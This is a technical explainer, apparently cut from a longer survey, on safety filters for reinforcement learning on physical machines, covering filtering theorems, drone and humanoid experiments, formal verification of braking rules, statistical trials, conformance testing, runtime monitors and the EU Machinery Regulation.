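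Each filtered training step took about five times as long to compute, but the learner passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps. On a real machine, where the length of a step is fixed, needing fewer steps would shorten training.

In the second set of experiments, the team trained task policies in a more detailed simulation that included the drone's software, random variations and noise. They then flew each finished policy five times on the real drone with the safety policy on. The maximum return was 375.

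| Training | Training steps with a violation (simulation) | Return (real flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 14.3% | 311.7 |
| Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 |
| Filtered, correction weight 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| Filtered, correction weight 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 |

The drop in violations from 47.7% to 2.7% happened in simulation, and no policy learned on the drone itself. The policy with the lowest violation rate was not the one with the highest return. In the real flights, a task policy worked better with a safety policy if it had trained with one. Its return was up to 20% higher than with ordinary training, but a simple penalty for violations achieved most of that gain.

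The safety policy in these flights did not account for the largest prediction errors. The maximum was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the team set the disturbance bound at 0.052, three standard deviations above the mean error.

### The theorem that filtering costs nothing

In their 2025 work, Oh and colleagues give a full proof of the point that Hsu and colleagues made in principle, that a perfect safety policy does not reduce the best performance a learner can reach. A perfect safety policy meets two conditions in every state of the largest safe set $\Omega^*$:

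$$\phi(s,\tilde a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every proposal } \tilde a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every safe action } a$$

The theorem guarantees three things when a task policy trains and runs behind such a safety policy. First, the machine never leaves the safe set during training. Second, an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems also converges with the safety policy in place. Third, if the task policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible behind the safety policy, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

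The proof treats the machine and its safety policy as a single new machine, which accepts any proposal:

1. Let $V_\phi(s)$ be the best return from state $s$ on the new machine. It satisfies

$$V_\phi(s) = \max_{\tilde a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,\tilde a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\phi(s') \mid s, \phi(s,\tilde a)\big] \Big\}.$$

2. The proposals enter this equation only through $\phi(s,\tilde a)$. Under the two conditions, the possible values of $\phi(s,\tilde a)$ are exactly the safe actions. For the carriage, proposals from −2 to 2 m/s² produce every action from −2 to 1.12 and no others.

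3. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over the safe actions. This gives the equation for the best return $V_{\text{safe}}(s)$ of a policy restricted to safe actions:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\}$$

4. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so $V_\phi = V_{\text{safe}}$.

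5. A task policy that runs behind the same safety policy executes the same actions as in training and earns the same return.

The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe proposal. Replacement and projection lead to the same best return, so the differences in the benchmark are in how quickly and reliably a learner reaches it. The convergence argument assumes that the learner records its proposals, because these are the actions the new machine receives.

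The theorem relies on the following assumptions:

- The safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it.
- The machine's behaviour and the reward function do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- A perfect safety policy exists and also stays the same.
- The learning algorithm's own conditions for convergence still hold, such as enough exploration.

The last assumption is a strong one, because convergence proofs mostly cover finite tables or simplified settings and rarely large neural networks. The theorem also does not limit how long learning takes. It compares the learned policy with the best safe policy, so a task that rewards unsafe behaviour will yield less reward with a safety policy than without one.

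### How far the theorem holds for imperfect safety policies

If a safety policy is sound but too cautious, the proof still works when "safe actions" means the actions the policy permits, provided the policy leaves all of those actions unchanged. The learner can then reach the best return available within the permitted actions. How much return it loses compared with a perfect safety policy depends on the task.

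The loss may be small. If the carriage starts at rest 1.10 m from the end stop, it can reach the stop and halt in 1.48 s by accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking as late as possible. If the safety policy assumes braking of only 1.8 m/s², the trip takes 1.52 s, less than 3% longer. But the loss is total if a robot must pass through a doorway and the safety policy requires 5 cm more clearance than the doorway has, because the robot will never get through, however long it trains.

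If a safety policy misses some unsafe actions, the theorem's first claim, that training is safe, no longer holds. The learner may even choose the missed actions more often over time, because training reinforces whatever earns reward.

Some designs also break the assumption that the safety policy stays the same. A shield that updates during learning changes how the machine responds to the learner's actions. Some predictive safety policies fall back on a stored plan when the solver is late. Their output then depends on that plan as well as on the state, so the same proposed action in the same state can have different results.

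Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect safety policies on two simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square boundary in the other. Both safety policies used a learned backup controller. One used a learned value function, and the other simulated the backup for up to 100 steps and required the robot to come almost to rest. They compared these policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, which they ran with episodes ending at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits violations on average. They ran each method with five random seeds.

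The safety policy that simulated the backup had no violations in 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The one using the value function had some, but fewer than SAC or CPO. Both safety policies matched or exceeded the final return of the comparison methods. On the circle task, the agent with the simulated backup learned faster than the others and reached a clearly higher return, probably because it wasted less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

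These results support training with an imperfect safety policy, but they do not test the theorem directly, because neither safety policy was perfect and nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks. The simulation check also used the simulator itself as its model, so there was no modelling error. The team chose the value function's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations, which would mean causing violations on a real machine. In the 2026 version of the paper, Oh and colleagues state more explicitly that the formal guarantees need a perfect safety policy, while approximate ones offer a practical improvement.

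### Whether the task policy comes to depend on the safety policy

A learner that has always had a safety policy may never learn to be safe by itself. In the drone simulations, with a correction weight of 1, the task policy earned a return of 214.1 with the safety policy on and 31.2 with it off. At a weight of 10, switching off the safety policy did not lower the average return, but the drone still broke its limits, so good performance without the safety policy does not prove that the task policy is safe.

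Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train a task policy that can do without a safety policy in use. During training, a control barrier function filters the actions, and the reward includes an extra term:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = \min\Big\{0,\; \frac{dh}{dt}(s,\tilde a) + \alpha h(s)\Big\} + \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\tilde a - a\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big) - 1$$

The first part penalises a proposed action according to how far it breaks the barrier condition. The rest penalises the difference between the proposed and executed actions. This penalty grows with the difference, at a rate set by $\sigma$, up to a maximum of 1 point.

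The team tested each part on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The success rates come from 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Safety policy on in the test | Safety policy off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Extra reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Safety policy only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety policy and extra term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

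The policy trained with only the safety policy did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. The extra reward term prevented most of this dependence, but the policy trained with both still succeeded in only 92.7% of layouts without the safety policy, compared with 99.0% with it. Most of the success without the safety policy came from the reward term, since the policy trained with that term alone succeeded in 91.9% of layouts. Training with the safety policy mattered more for avoiding violations while the robot was learning and for coping with disturbances. With random noise added to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts without its safety policy, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone.

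Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine with no safety policy. The robot walked around obstacles even when its speed command pointed straight at them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the method. The paper gives no success rates for these trials. The team left out the safety policy because sensor noise makes the robot's estimate of its own state unreliable and the robot's computer has little time to spare. Without a safety policy, there is no independent check on the network, which was wrong in 7% of the simpler simulated layouts, although a noisy estimate would weaken that check.

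### Keeping the safety policy in use

Two methods from 2026 keep the same safety policy in training and in use. In Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, the safety policy is itself a neural network fast enough to run on a humanoid. A safety critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the smallest margin that will follow an action, and a second network learns to turn each proposal into a permitted action by minimising

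$$\|a - \tilde a\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; \delta - Q(s,a)\},$$

where $\delta$ is a reserve and λ is a large weight. If some actions have a predicted margin above $\delta$, the network approximates projection. If none do, it moves towards the action with the largest predicted margin, so it still has a sensible answer when a failure is unavoidable. With ideal training, the margin it achieves falls short of the best by at most the squared width of the action range divided by λ. For the carriage, whose actions span 4 m/s², a weight of 1,000 would keep the shortfall to 1.6 cm.

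The task policy trains with this network in place, using only the task reward. That reward does not discourage unsafe proposals, so the method depends on keeping the safety policy. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the ideal version and state that the learned version has no formal guarantee.

Their tests show how much a task policy gains by training behind its safety policy. In a car-circling task similar to Oh and colleagues', the full method earned a return of 19.2 with no violations. When the task policy did not train behind the safety policy, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of runs were unsafe. In another task, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk without any part of its body entering protected areas. With the safety policy, it stayed safe in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, up from 80.37% without one, and kept 97% of its return. A handwritten barrier function kept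 it safe in 99.71% of runs with almost the same return, so the learned safety policy's advantage in this task was modest. In a demonstration on a real G1, the robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the protected area after a strong one, but the team collected no statistics.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to contests between robots. In a simulated game, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trains a safety policy against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the task policies with that safety policy in place.

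A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The theorem for this game is that, if both players have perfect safety policies, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. If one player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because its safety policy would leave the new policy's actions unchanged. This would contradict the assumption that the pair is an equilibrium of the filtered game.

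In the simulated games, Wu and colleagues' method won more often than eight other safe reinforcement learning methods, each of which trained a single policy for both safety and the task. It was also the hardest to exploit, meaning that its strongest opponent in the tests gained less than any other method's strongest opponent did. The theorem covers only opponents that stay safe themselves, so the robot could still lose to one that is willing to risk its own fall or a collision. The safety policy was trained against a hostile opponent, which is meant to keep the robot safe in that case too.

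## How is a safety policy verified before learning starts?

A safety policy has to work from the first training episode, so before learning starts, its designer needs evidence for four separate claims about it.

| Claim | Source of evidence |
|---|---|
| The failure set covers the hazards | hazard analysis by people who know the machine |
| The machine can always stay in the safe set | a proof, a solver or simulated trials |
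| The model and its disturbance bound cover the real machine | measurements on the machine |
| The code follows the design and meets its deadline | analysis of the code and timing on the real computer |

No calculation can show that the failure set includes every failure that matters. A policy proven to keep the carriage off its end stop can still let the motor overheat if nobody included high winding temperatures in the set.

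The other claims are usually easier to establish for a safety policy than for a task policy, because a safety policy is simpler and, as Heck and colleagues stress, does not depend on the task policy. For the carriage, the safety policy is a single inequality. This advantage shrinks if the safety policy is a large neural network, because somebody then has to verify that network.

### Proving the braking rule

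With a theorem prover, a designer can cover every state and every proposal at once. Differential dynamic logic is a language for such proofs that combines a program's decisions with equations of motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate it with a train that must stop before a given point on the track, which is the same problem as the carriage and its end stop. The statement to prove is

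$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl};\, \text{Plant})^*]\; \text{Safe}.$$

It means that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true after any number of cycles in which the controller acts and the machine then moves. For the carriage, at distance $d$ from the stop and speed $v$, the four parts are:

- **Init:** there is room to brake, $d \ge v^2/2B$.
- **Ctrl:** brake at $B$, or accelerate at $A$ if $d \ge vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + (v+AT)^2/2B$.
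- **Plant:** the carriage moves with the chosen acceleration for at most $T$ seconds, without reversing.
- **Safe:** the carriage has not passed the stop, $d \ge 0$.

Ctrl does not specify which permitted action to take, so the proof covers any task policy that chooses between them. It relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true from cycle to cycle. Here the invariant is the same as Init:

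1. The invariant is true at the start, by assumption.
2. It implies safety, because $v^2/2B$ is never negative and $d$ is at least as large.
3. Braking preserves it. After $t$ seconds the carriage has used $vt - \tfrac12 Bt^2$ metres and needs another $(v-Bt)^2/2B$ to stop. These add up to $v^2/2B$, the distance it needed before.
4. Acceleration preserves it. The distance used plus the distance still needed to stop grows with time, so it is largest after $T$ seconds. Ctrl has already checked that there is room for that.
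5. The carriage always has a permitted action, because braking has no condition attached.

A proof assistant such as KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof mechanically. The result holds for every position and speed, without dividing them into a grid, and for all positive values of $A$, $B$ and $T$. If an engineer fits stronger brakes, the same proof covers the rule with its new numbers.

If a carriage accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and the cycle is 0.1 s, then at 1.8 m/s it needs 1.19 m of room ahead before it may accelerate. With only 1.10 m, the rule makes it brake. A companion tool, ModelPlex, can turn the conditions in Ctrl into code that checks proposed actions while the machine runs.

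The proof assumes that no cycle lasts longer than $T$. Suppose the carriage has exactly 1.19 m left before the stop, starts to accelerate, and the computer delivers the next command after 0.12 s instead of 0.1 s. Even with full braking from then on, the carriage hits the stop at about 0.57 m/s. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on the actual computer's computing time, not just an average. This limit is fairly easy to find for a single inequality, which takes the same few operations every time, but harder for an optimisation solver, whose running time depends on the state.

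### Proofs that allow for later measurements

If the designer does not know the machine well, a fixed proof must use cautious numbers, which make the safety policy restrictive. Feng and colleagues build on Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method but leave the unknown quantities in the proof as symbols. They call the result an adaptive shield. The safety policy fills in bounds on these quantities as it gathers measurements.

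In one of its examples, the real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The safety policy assumes the weakest braking that its bounds allow, $\theta_{\min} B - \varphi_{\max}$. For the carriage at 1.10 m and 1.8 m/s, the effect of better bounds is large:

| Known range of θ | Known upper limit on φ | Weakest braking | Largest permitted command |
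|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.05 m/s² | 1.85 m/s² | 0.36 m/s² |
| 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.01 m/s² | 1.97 m/s² | 0.97 m/s² |
| exactly 1 | 0 | 2 m/s² | 1.12 m/s² |

The designer must also prove that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe. Otherwise, a new measurement could leave a stationary carriage outside its safe set.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound may be wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, adding $4.75\,\sigma$ to a reading gives an upper bound that is wrong at most one time in a million. With $\sigma = 0.1$ m/s², the required allowance is 0.48 m/s² for a single reading and 0.095 m/s² for the average of 25 independent readings.

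Some unknowns vary from place to place. Suppose the rail slopes by an unknown amount, which adds up to 0.5 m/s² of acceleration towards the stop, and this amount changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre of rail. A reading $\omega_i$ at position $x_i$ then gives a looser bound further away. Feng and colleagues combine readings with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k\,|x - x_i|\big) + z\,\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

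Here $k$ is the largest change per metre and $z$ depends on the accepted chance of error. Using nearby readings keeps the first term small, and spreading the weight over many readings keeps the second small.

Without any readings, the safety policy must assume that the slope reduces the carriage's braking deceleration by 0.5 m/s² everywhere, so the carriage needs 1.08 m to stop from 1.8 m/s. If readings show that the reduction is at most 0.1 m/s² at the carriage's present position, it can be at most about 0.32 m/s² anywhere within the next 1.08 m. The stopping distance then falls to 0.96 m.

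The learner may decide how to weight the readings and how to divide a total risk budget, such as one in a million, among the updates. These decisions affect only how permissive the safety policy becomes, as long as the learner follows two rules. It must choose readings before looking at their values, and it may not reuse a reading in a later cycle. Without the first rule, a learner could take 20 readings and keep only the most favourable. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, the most favourable of the 20 bounds has a 64% chance.

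This approach still needs human insight to find the invariant. If the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can settle all the remaining proof steps. Otherwise, some steps may need manual work. The guarantee also depends on the assumed form of the unknowns. If the carriage's brakes fade as they heat up, $\theta$ is not constant, and bounds learned on cold brakes may be wrong for hot ones.

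### Checking a learned barrier

If the safety policy uses a neural network as its control barrier function $h$, nobody can read the invariant off a formula. A verification program instead searches for a counterexample, a state where $h$ promises safety but no action satisfies the barrier condition:

$$h(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_a \frac{dh}{dt}(s,a) < -\alpha h(s)$$

The program also searches for failure states where $h$ is not negative. If it proves that neither kind of state exists, the barrier is valid for the model.

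A very small network shows how this works. For carriage speeds from 0 to 3 m/s, let

$$h = d - 0.5v - 0.5\max(0,\, v-1) - 0.5\max(0,\, v-2).$$

Each $\max$ is one artificial neuron, which is either off (output zero) or on. For each combination of on and off neurons, $h$ is a straight-line function, so a solver can check each combination separately. Under full braking, $h$ changes at the rate $1-v$ below 1 m/s, $2-v$ between 1 and 2 m/s, and $3-v$ above that. None of these rates is negative in its range, so braking always satisfies the barrier condition and the network passes. The network is restrictive, though, because at 1.8 m/s it requires 1.30 m of rail when 0.81 m is enough.

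Suppose training had produced 0.3 instead of the second 0.5. Between 1 and 2 m/s, the rate under full braking becomes $1.6 - v$, which is negative at 1.8 m/s. The solver returns a counterexample at $d = 1.14$ m and $v = 1.8$ m/s, where $h$ is zero and about to fall. The carriage could still stop from there, so a failed check does not always indicate a real danger. But the carriage would leave the set that $h$ is supposed to keep it in, so the proof fails. The designer can add the counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and check it again.

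The number of combinations can double with every neuron, so 100 neurons can have about $10^{30}$. Solvers rule out most of them in groups, but the time this takes is hard to predict.

A program can also calculate bounds on the network's output for a whole box of states. If the worst value in the box satisfies the condition, every state in the box passes. If not, the program splits the box and tries again. The bounds can be loose because simple interval arithmetic ignores the connections between neurons. For example, for a speed $v$ between 1 and 2 m/s, $\max(0,v) - \max(0,v-1)$ is always 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 1 to 2 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second, so the difference ranges from 0 to 2. Halving the box halves the excess. More advanced methods bound each neuron by a straight-line function of the input, which gives exactly 1 here.

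Splitting has the same problem as the grid when there are many variables, although a program can leave large boxes whole where the condition holds easily. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report that finding and verifying such barriers scales poorly with the number of state variables. They write that earlier provably safe learning methods struggle or become impractical on problems with up to ten variables. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables.

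### What trials can show

Trials do not need a proof or even a readable safety policy, but they give only statistical evidence. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound when no trial has failed:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the designer then repairs the safety policy, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

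At ten seconds per run, a carriage completes 3,000 trials in just over eight hours. But a failure rate of 0.1% still allows about one collision every three hours. To lower the bound to one in a million, the carriage would have to run without failure for almost a year. Simulated trials are much faster, but they establish a failure rate only for the simulator.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and those conditions include the task policy. Suppose the trials used a trained task policy that proposed a dangerous action in only one run out of a hundred. Then only 30 of the 3,000 trials tested whether the safety policy could stop a dangerous action. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% in such runs. If the designer then starts training a new task policy that proposes dangerous actions in every run, up to 9.5% of its runs could end in a collision,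 despite the earlier bound of 0.1%.

A better test replaces the task policy with one designed to cause a failure. For the carriage, that policy proposes full acceleration in every cycle. On a more complicated machine, nobody may know which proposals are the most dangerous, and a policy trained to cause failures may not find them.

The trials must also be independent. If damp weather weakens the brakes for a whole day, all 100 runs that day may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 3,000 runs spread over 30 days count as only 30 trials. Testing under different loads, temperatures and amounts of wear therefore matters as much as the number of runs.

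### Comparing the machine with its model

A proof about the model applies to the real machine only if the disturbance bound is large enough. Conformance testing checks this by comparing recorded behaviour with the model's predictions. After each cycle, the difference between the measured and predicted states is

$$e_k = x_{k+1} - \hat f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $\hat f$ is the model without disturbances. If an error is larger than the bound, and sensor noise cannot account for it, the bound is wrong.

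Sensor noise can make a single cycle hard to interpret. Suppose the designer expects the carriage to brake at 1.8 to 2 m/s², and its measured speed falls by 0.17 m/s in a 0.1 s cycle. This suggests braking of only 1.7 m/s², but if each speed reading may be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9 m/s². If the speed falls by 1.53 m/s over nine cycles, the average is again 1.7 m/s². The same sensor error now changes that average by only about 0.02 m/s², so the brakes are definitely weaker than the designer assumed.

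Longer comparisons also show how errors build up, and the test can reveal effects that the model omits. If the model leaves out a 50 ms brake delay, for example, a carriage moving at 1.8 m/s travels 9 cm further than predicted before it stops.

A conformance test can refute a bound but cannot prove one. Suppose the designer records 999 errors and takes the largest as the bound. If future errors come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being larger. Over an hour of 36,000 cycles, the carriage's error would exceed the bound 36 times on average. The designer has to add a margin or find a physical reason why errors cannot be much larger, such as a lower limit on the friction of the brake pads.

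The recordings should cover the situations where the safety policy has to intervene, which are the most dangerous to test. For the carriage, the virtual end stop described earlier allows full-speed braking tests without a collision. Even a small set of recordings can expose a bad bound. In the Crazyflie drone experiments, the largest recorded error was more than twice the disturbance bound, so the bound would have failed a strict conformance test before the first flight. An online monitor can continue the same comparison while the machine learns.

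### Letting the learner choose only certified policies

Another approach restricts the learner to a class of policies that are all safe. The designer verifies the whole class once, and training cannot produce a policy outside it.

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) verify a safety policy before learning starts for a simulated quadcopter that has to reach a point and hover there. At each decision, the learner picks one feedback controller from a finite list rather than commanding the motors directly. For instance, it might pick a forceful controller when the quadcopter is far from its target and a gentler one nearby.

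Switching between controllers can be unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose that controller 1 lowers an energy-like measure $V_1$ by 10% per cycle but raises another measure, $V_2$, by 30%, while controller 2 lowers $V_2$ by 10% and raises $V_1$ by 30%. Each controller used alone brings its own measure down toward zero. If the learner alternates between them, both measures grow by 17% every two cycles.

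Tsai and colleagues therefore require one measure that falls under every controller. It has the form $V(z) = z^\top P z$, where $z$ contains 14 tracking errors, such as the errors in position and velocity. If the matrix $A_i$ describes how the errors change under controller $i$, the condition is

$$A_i^\top P + P A_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for every } i,$$

with the same positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q$ throughout. When the target path is steady, $V$ then falls whichever controller the learner picks, including one that it picks at random to explore.

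The certified set contains the states where $V$ is at most some level $\rho$. This level has to be low enough that every error in the set stays within its limit, and high enough that the controllers can offset the increase in $V$ caused by the motion of the target path. If no level meets both requirements, the designer has to choose different controllers or a gentler path.

No safety policy has to run alongside the learner, so there are no interventions and no solver that could be late. However, the learner has a smaller choice of behaviour, because using a single measure for all controllers excludes some that would be safe in a carefully chosen order. The proof shows only that the tracking errors stay within limits, so "safe" does not include avoiding obstacles unless the limits reflect them. It also assumes an accurate model and motors that never reach their maximum thrust. Tsai and colleagues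 tested wind, modelling errors, sensor noise and delays in simulation, but their theorem does not cover these. If one of them takes the quadcopter out of the certified set, there is no separate safety policy to intervene.

Yun and colleagues give the learner much more freedom. Their method starts from a small base set around a resting state, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the machine safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup controller to reach this set quickly and without failure. In operation, a computer simulates the backup from the current state for a fixed time $T$. The machine may be in any state from which the backup safely reaches the base set within that time, much as in Bastani's check. The final layer of the task policy's network projects each output onto the actions that satisfy a barrier condition along the simulated path. Because this layer is part of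 the network, the learner trains through it, and every setting of the weights gives a safe policy.

Only the base set needs a certificate in advance. The backup is a neural network, but it doesn't need one because the simulation tests what it does from each state. This avoids the hardest part of checking a learned barrier. If the backup is poorly trained, it reaches the base set from fewer states and the task policy has less freedom to act, but the guarantee still holds.

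The method stayed safe in 100% of tests on two simulated tasks, keeping a wheeled vehicle in its lane and flying a drone with ten state variables through a vertical loop. It also outperformed all the methods Yun and colleagues compared it with. Their theorem shows that the best policy in the class is the best one this particular backup can certify, so a better policy may exist that is safe for some other reason. A longer $T$ certifies more states but adds constraints for the computer to solve in every cycle.

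The guarantee requires a known model with no random disturbances. It also requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment of the simulated path, but the computer checks only a finite number of moments. Yun and colleagues argue that these checks are sufficient if the mesh is fine enough and the control rate is fast enough. On a real machine, the designer would still need a conformance test and a margin for disturbances.

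### What the law requires

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. Anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as a manufacturer under the Regulation. However, the Regulation does not cover machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which exempts many reinforcement learning experiments. It also excludes most road vehicles, many aircraft products and weapons.

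The strictest procedure applies to safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and to such systems when they are built into a machine. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which discusses the Regulation with the European Commission, confirms in draft minutes from April 2026 that these products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent, government-approved organisation. A second list includes conventional logic units for safety functions. Their manufacturers may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

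The Regulation's wording concerns machine learning that performs a safety function, so a learned task policy behind a conventional braking rule should not trigger the stricter procedure by itself. A learned safety critic that decides when to brake probably would. It is less clear whether a critic that stops learning before the machine goes on sale would also trigger it. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so the term may or may not cover networks that learn only during development.

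The Commission's official guide could settle this question, although it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released chapters on four topics by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter on AI-supported safety functions.

Under the Regulation's rules for control systems, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly applies during the machine's learning phase. A fixed safety policy fits this rule well. An adaptive shield changes its own limits, so its manufacturer would have to show that none of the changes could create a hazard. A proof like that of Feng and colleagues would be a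 strong argument, but it leaves a small probability of error, which an assessor might not accept.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. They must be able to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year. People must be able to correct the machines at any time. The rules for control systems do not prescribe a method of proof or a number of trials.

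An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 changed how these rules relate to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Without it, machines with AI in a safety function would have had to meet both laws in full. Instead, the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements continue to apply in the meantime.

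### What the functional-safety standards require

Engineers usually follow IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, to show that an electronic safety function is reliable enough. The current edition dates from 2010. The draft of the third edition divides AI software into technology classes. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft applies on its own to class I, but applies to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

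Neither document was final in late 2026. The IEC, which publishes the standard, lists 13 November 2026 as the date voting closes on the second part of the new edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. The third part of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

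The guidance available now is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The second arrangement pairs a learned task policy with a safety policy that does not learn. Manufacturers can use established methods for the safety policy, so this arrangement is the easier choice for a machine that goes on sale before the new standards are ready.

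## How is a safety policy checked during learning, and how can it fail?

Suppose the carriage's brakes have worn and now deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. The carriage is again 1.10 m from the end stop and moving at 1.8 m/s. The safety policy lets it accelerate at 1.12 m/s² for one cycle, the most its proof allows. The carriage then brakes fully but still hits the stop at about 0.86 m/s. To stop in time with these brakes, it needed to slow down by at least 0.8 m/s² during that cycle.

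The proof is valid, but it shows that the carriage stops in time only if its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s², and they no longer can. Hardware wears during training, so the comparison between machine and model has to continue after training begins.

### Checking each step against the model

ModelPlex, the tool that turns a proved control rule into code, can also produce code that checks the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes three monitors, which the table applies to the carriage and the braking rule proved earlier.

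| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | before a command reaches the motor | the carriage has room to accelerate (1.19 m at 1.8 m/s) |
| Prediction monitor | before a command reaches the motor | it would still have room if the motor's output were off by a stated amount |
| Model monitor | after the carriage has moved | the model could have produced the new position and speed |

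The controller monitor serves as the safety policy described so far. The prediction monitor adds a margin. If the motor may accelerate the carriage 0.2 m/s² more than commanded, the carriage needs 1.21 m instead of 1.19 m.

The model monitor compares two successive states. If the carriage had distance $d$ and speed $v$, and the motor applied acceleration $a$ for a time $t$, the new values must satisfy

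$$v_{\text{new}} = v + at, \qquad d_{\text{new}} = d - vt - \tfrac12 at^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le T.$$

Under the last condition, a late command is also a violation. A theorem prover derives these formulas from the model before the machine runs, so each cycle requires only simple arithmetic.

Mitsch and Platzer reject two easier checks, watching for the failure itself and watching for the carriage to leave its safe set, because both detect the problem too late.

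No real machine satisfies the equations exactly, so the monitor needs tolerances. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives monitors that allow for bounded sensor errors and a bounded difference between the commanded and the actual action.

Even a well-designed model monitor would not have stopped the carriage with worn brakes in time. While the carriage accelerates, its motion matches the model because it isn't using the brakes. The mismatch appears only when it brakes, and by then it needs 1.14 m to stop and has 0.91 m. Mitsch and Platzer explain that a computer can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but for physical events "there is no way of reverting time". Their proof of recovery from a model violation assumes that the fallback controller takes over as soon as the violation starts.

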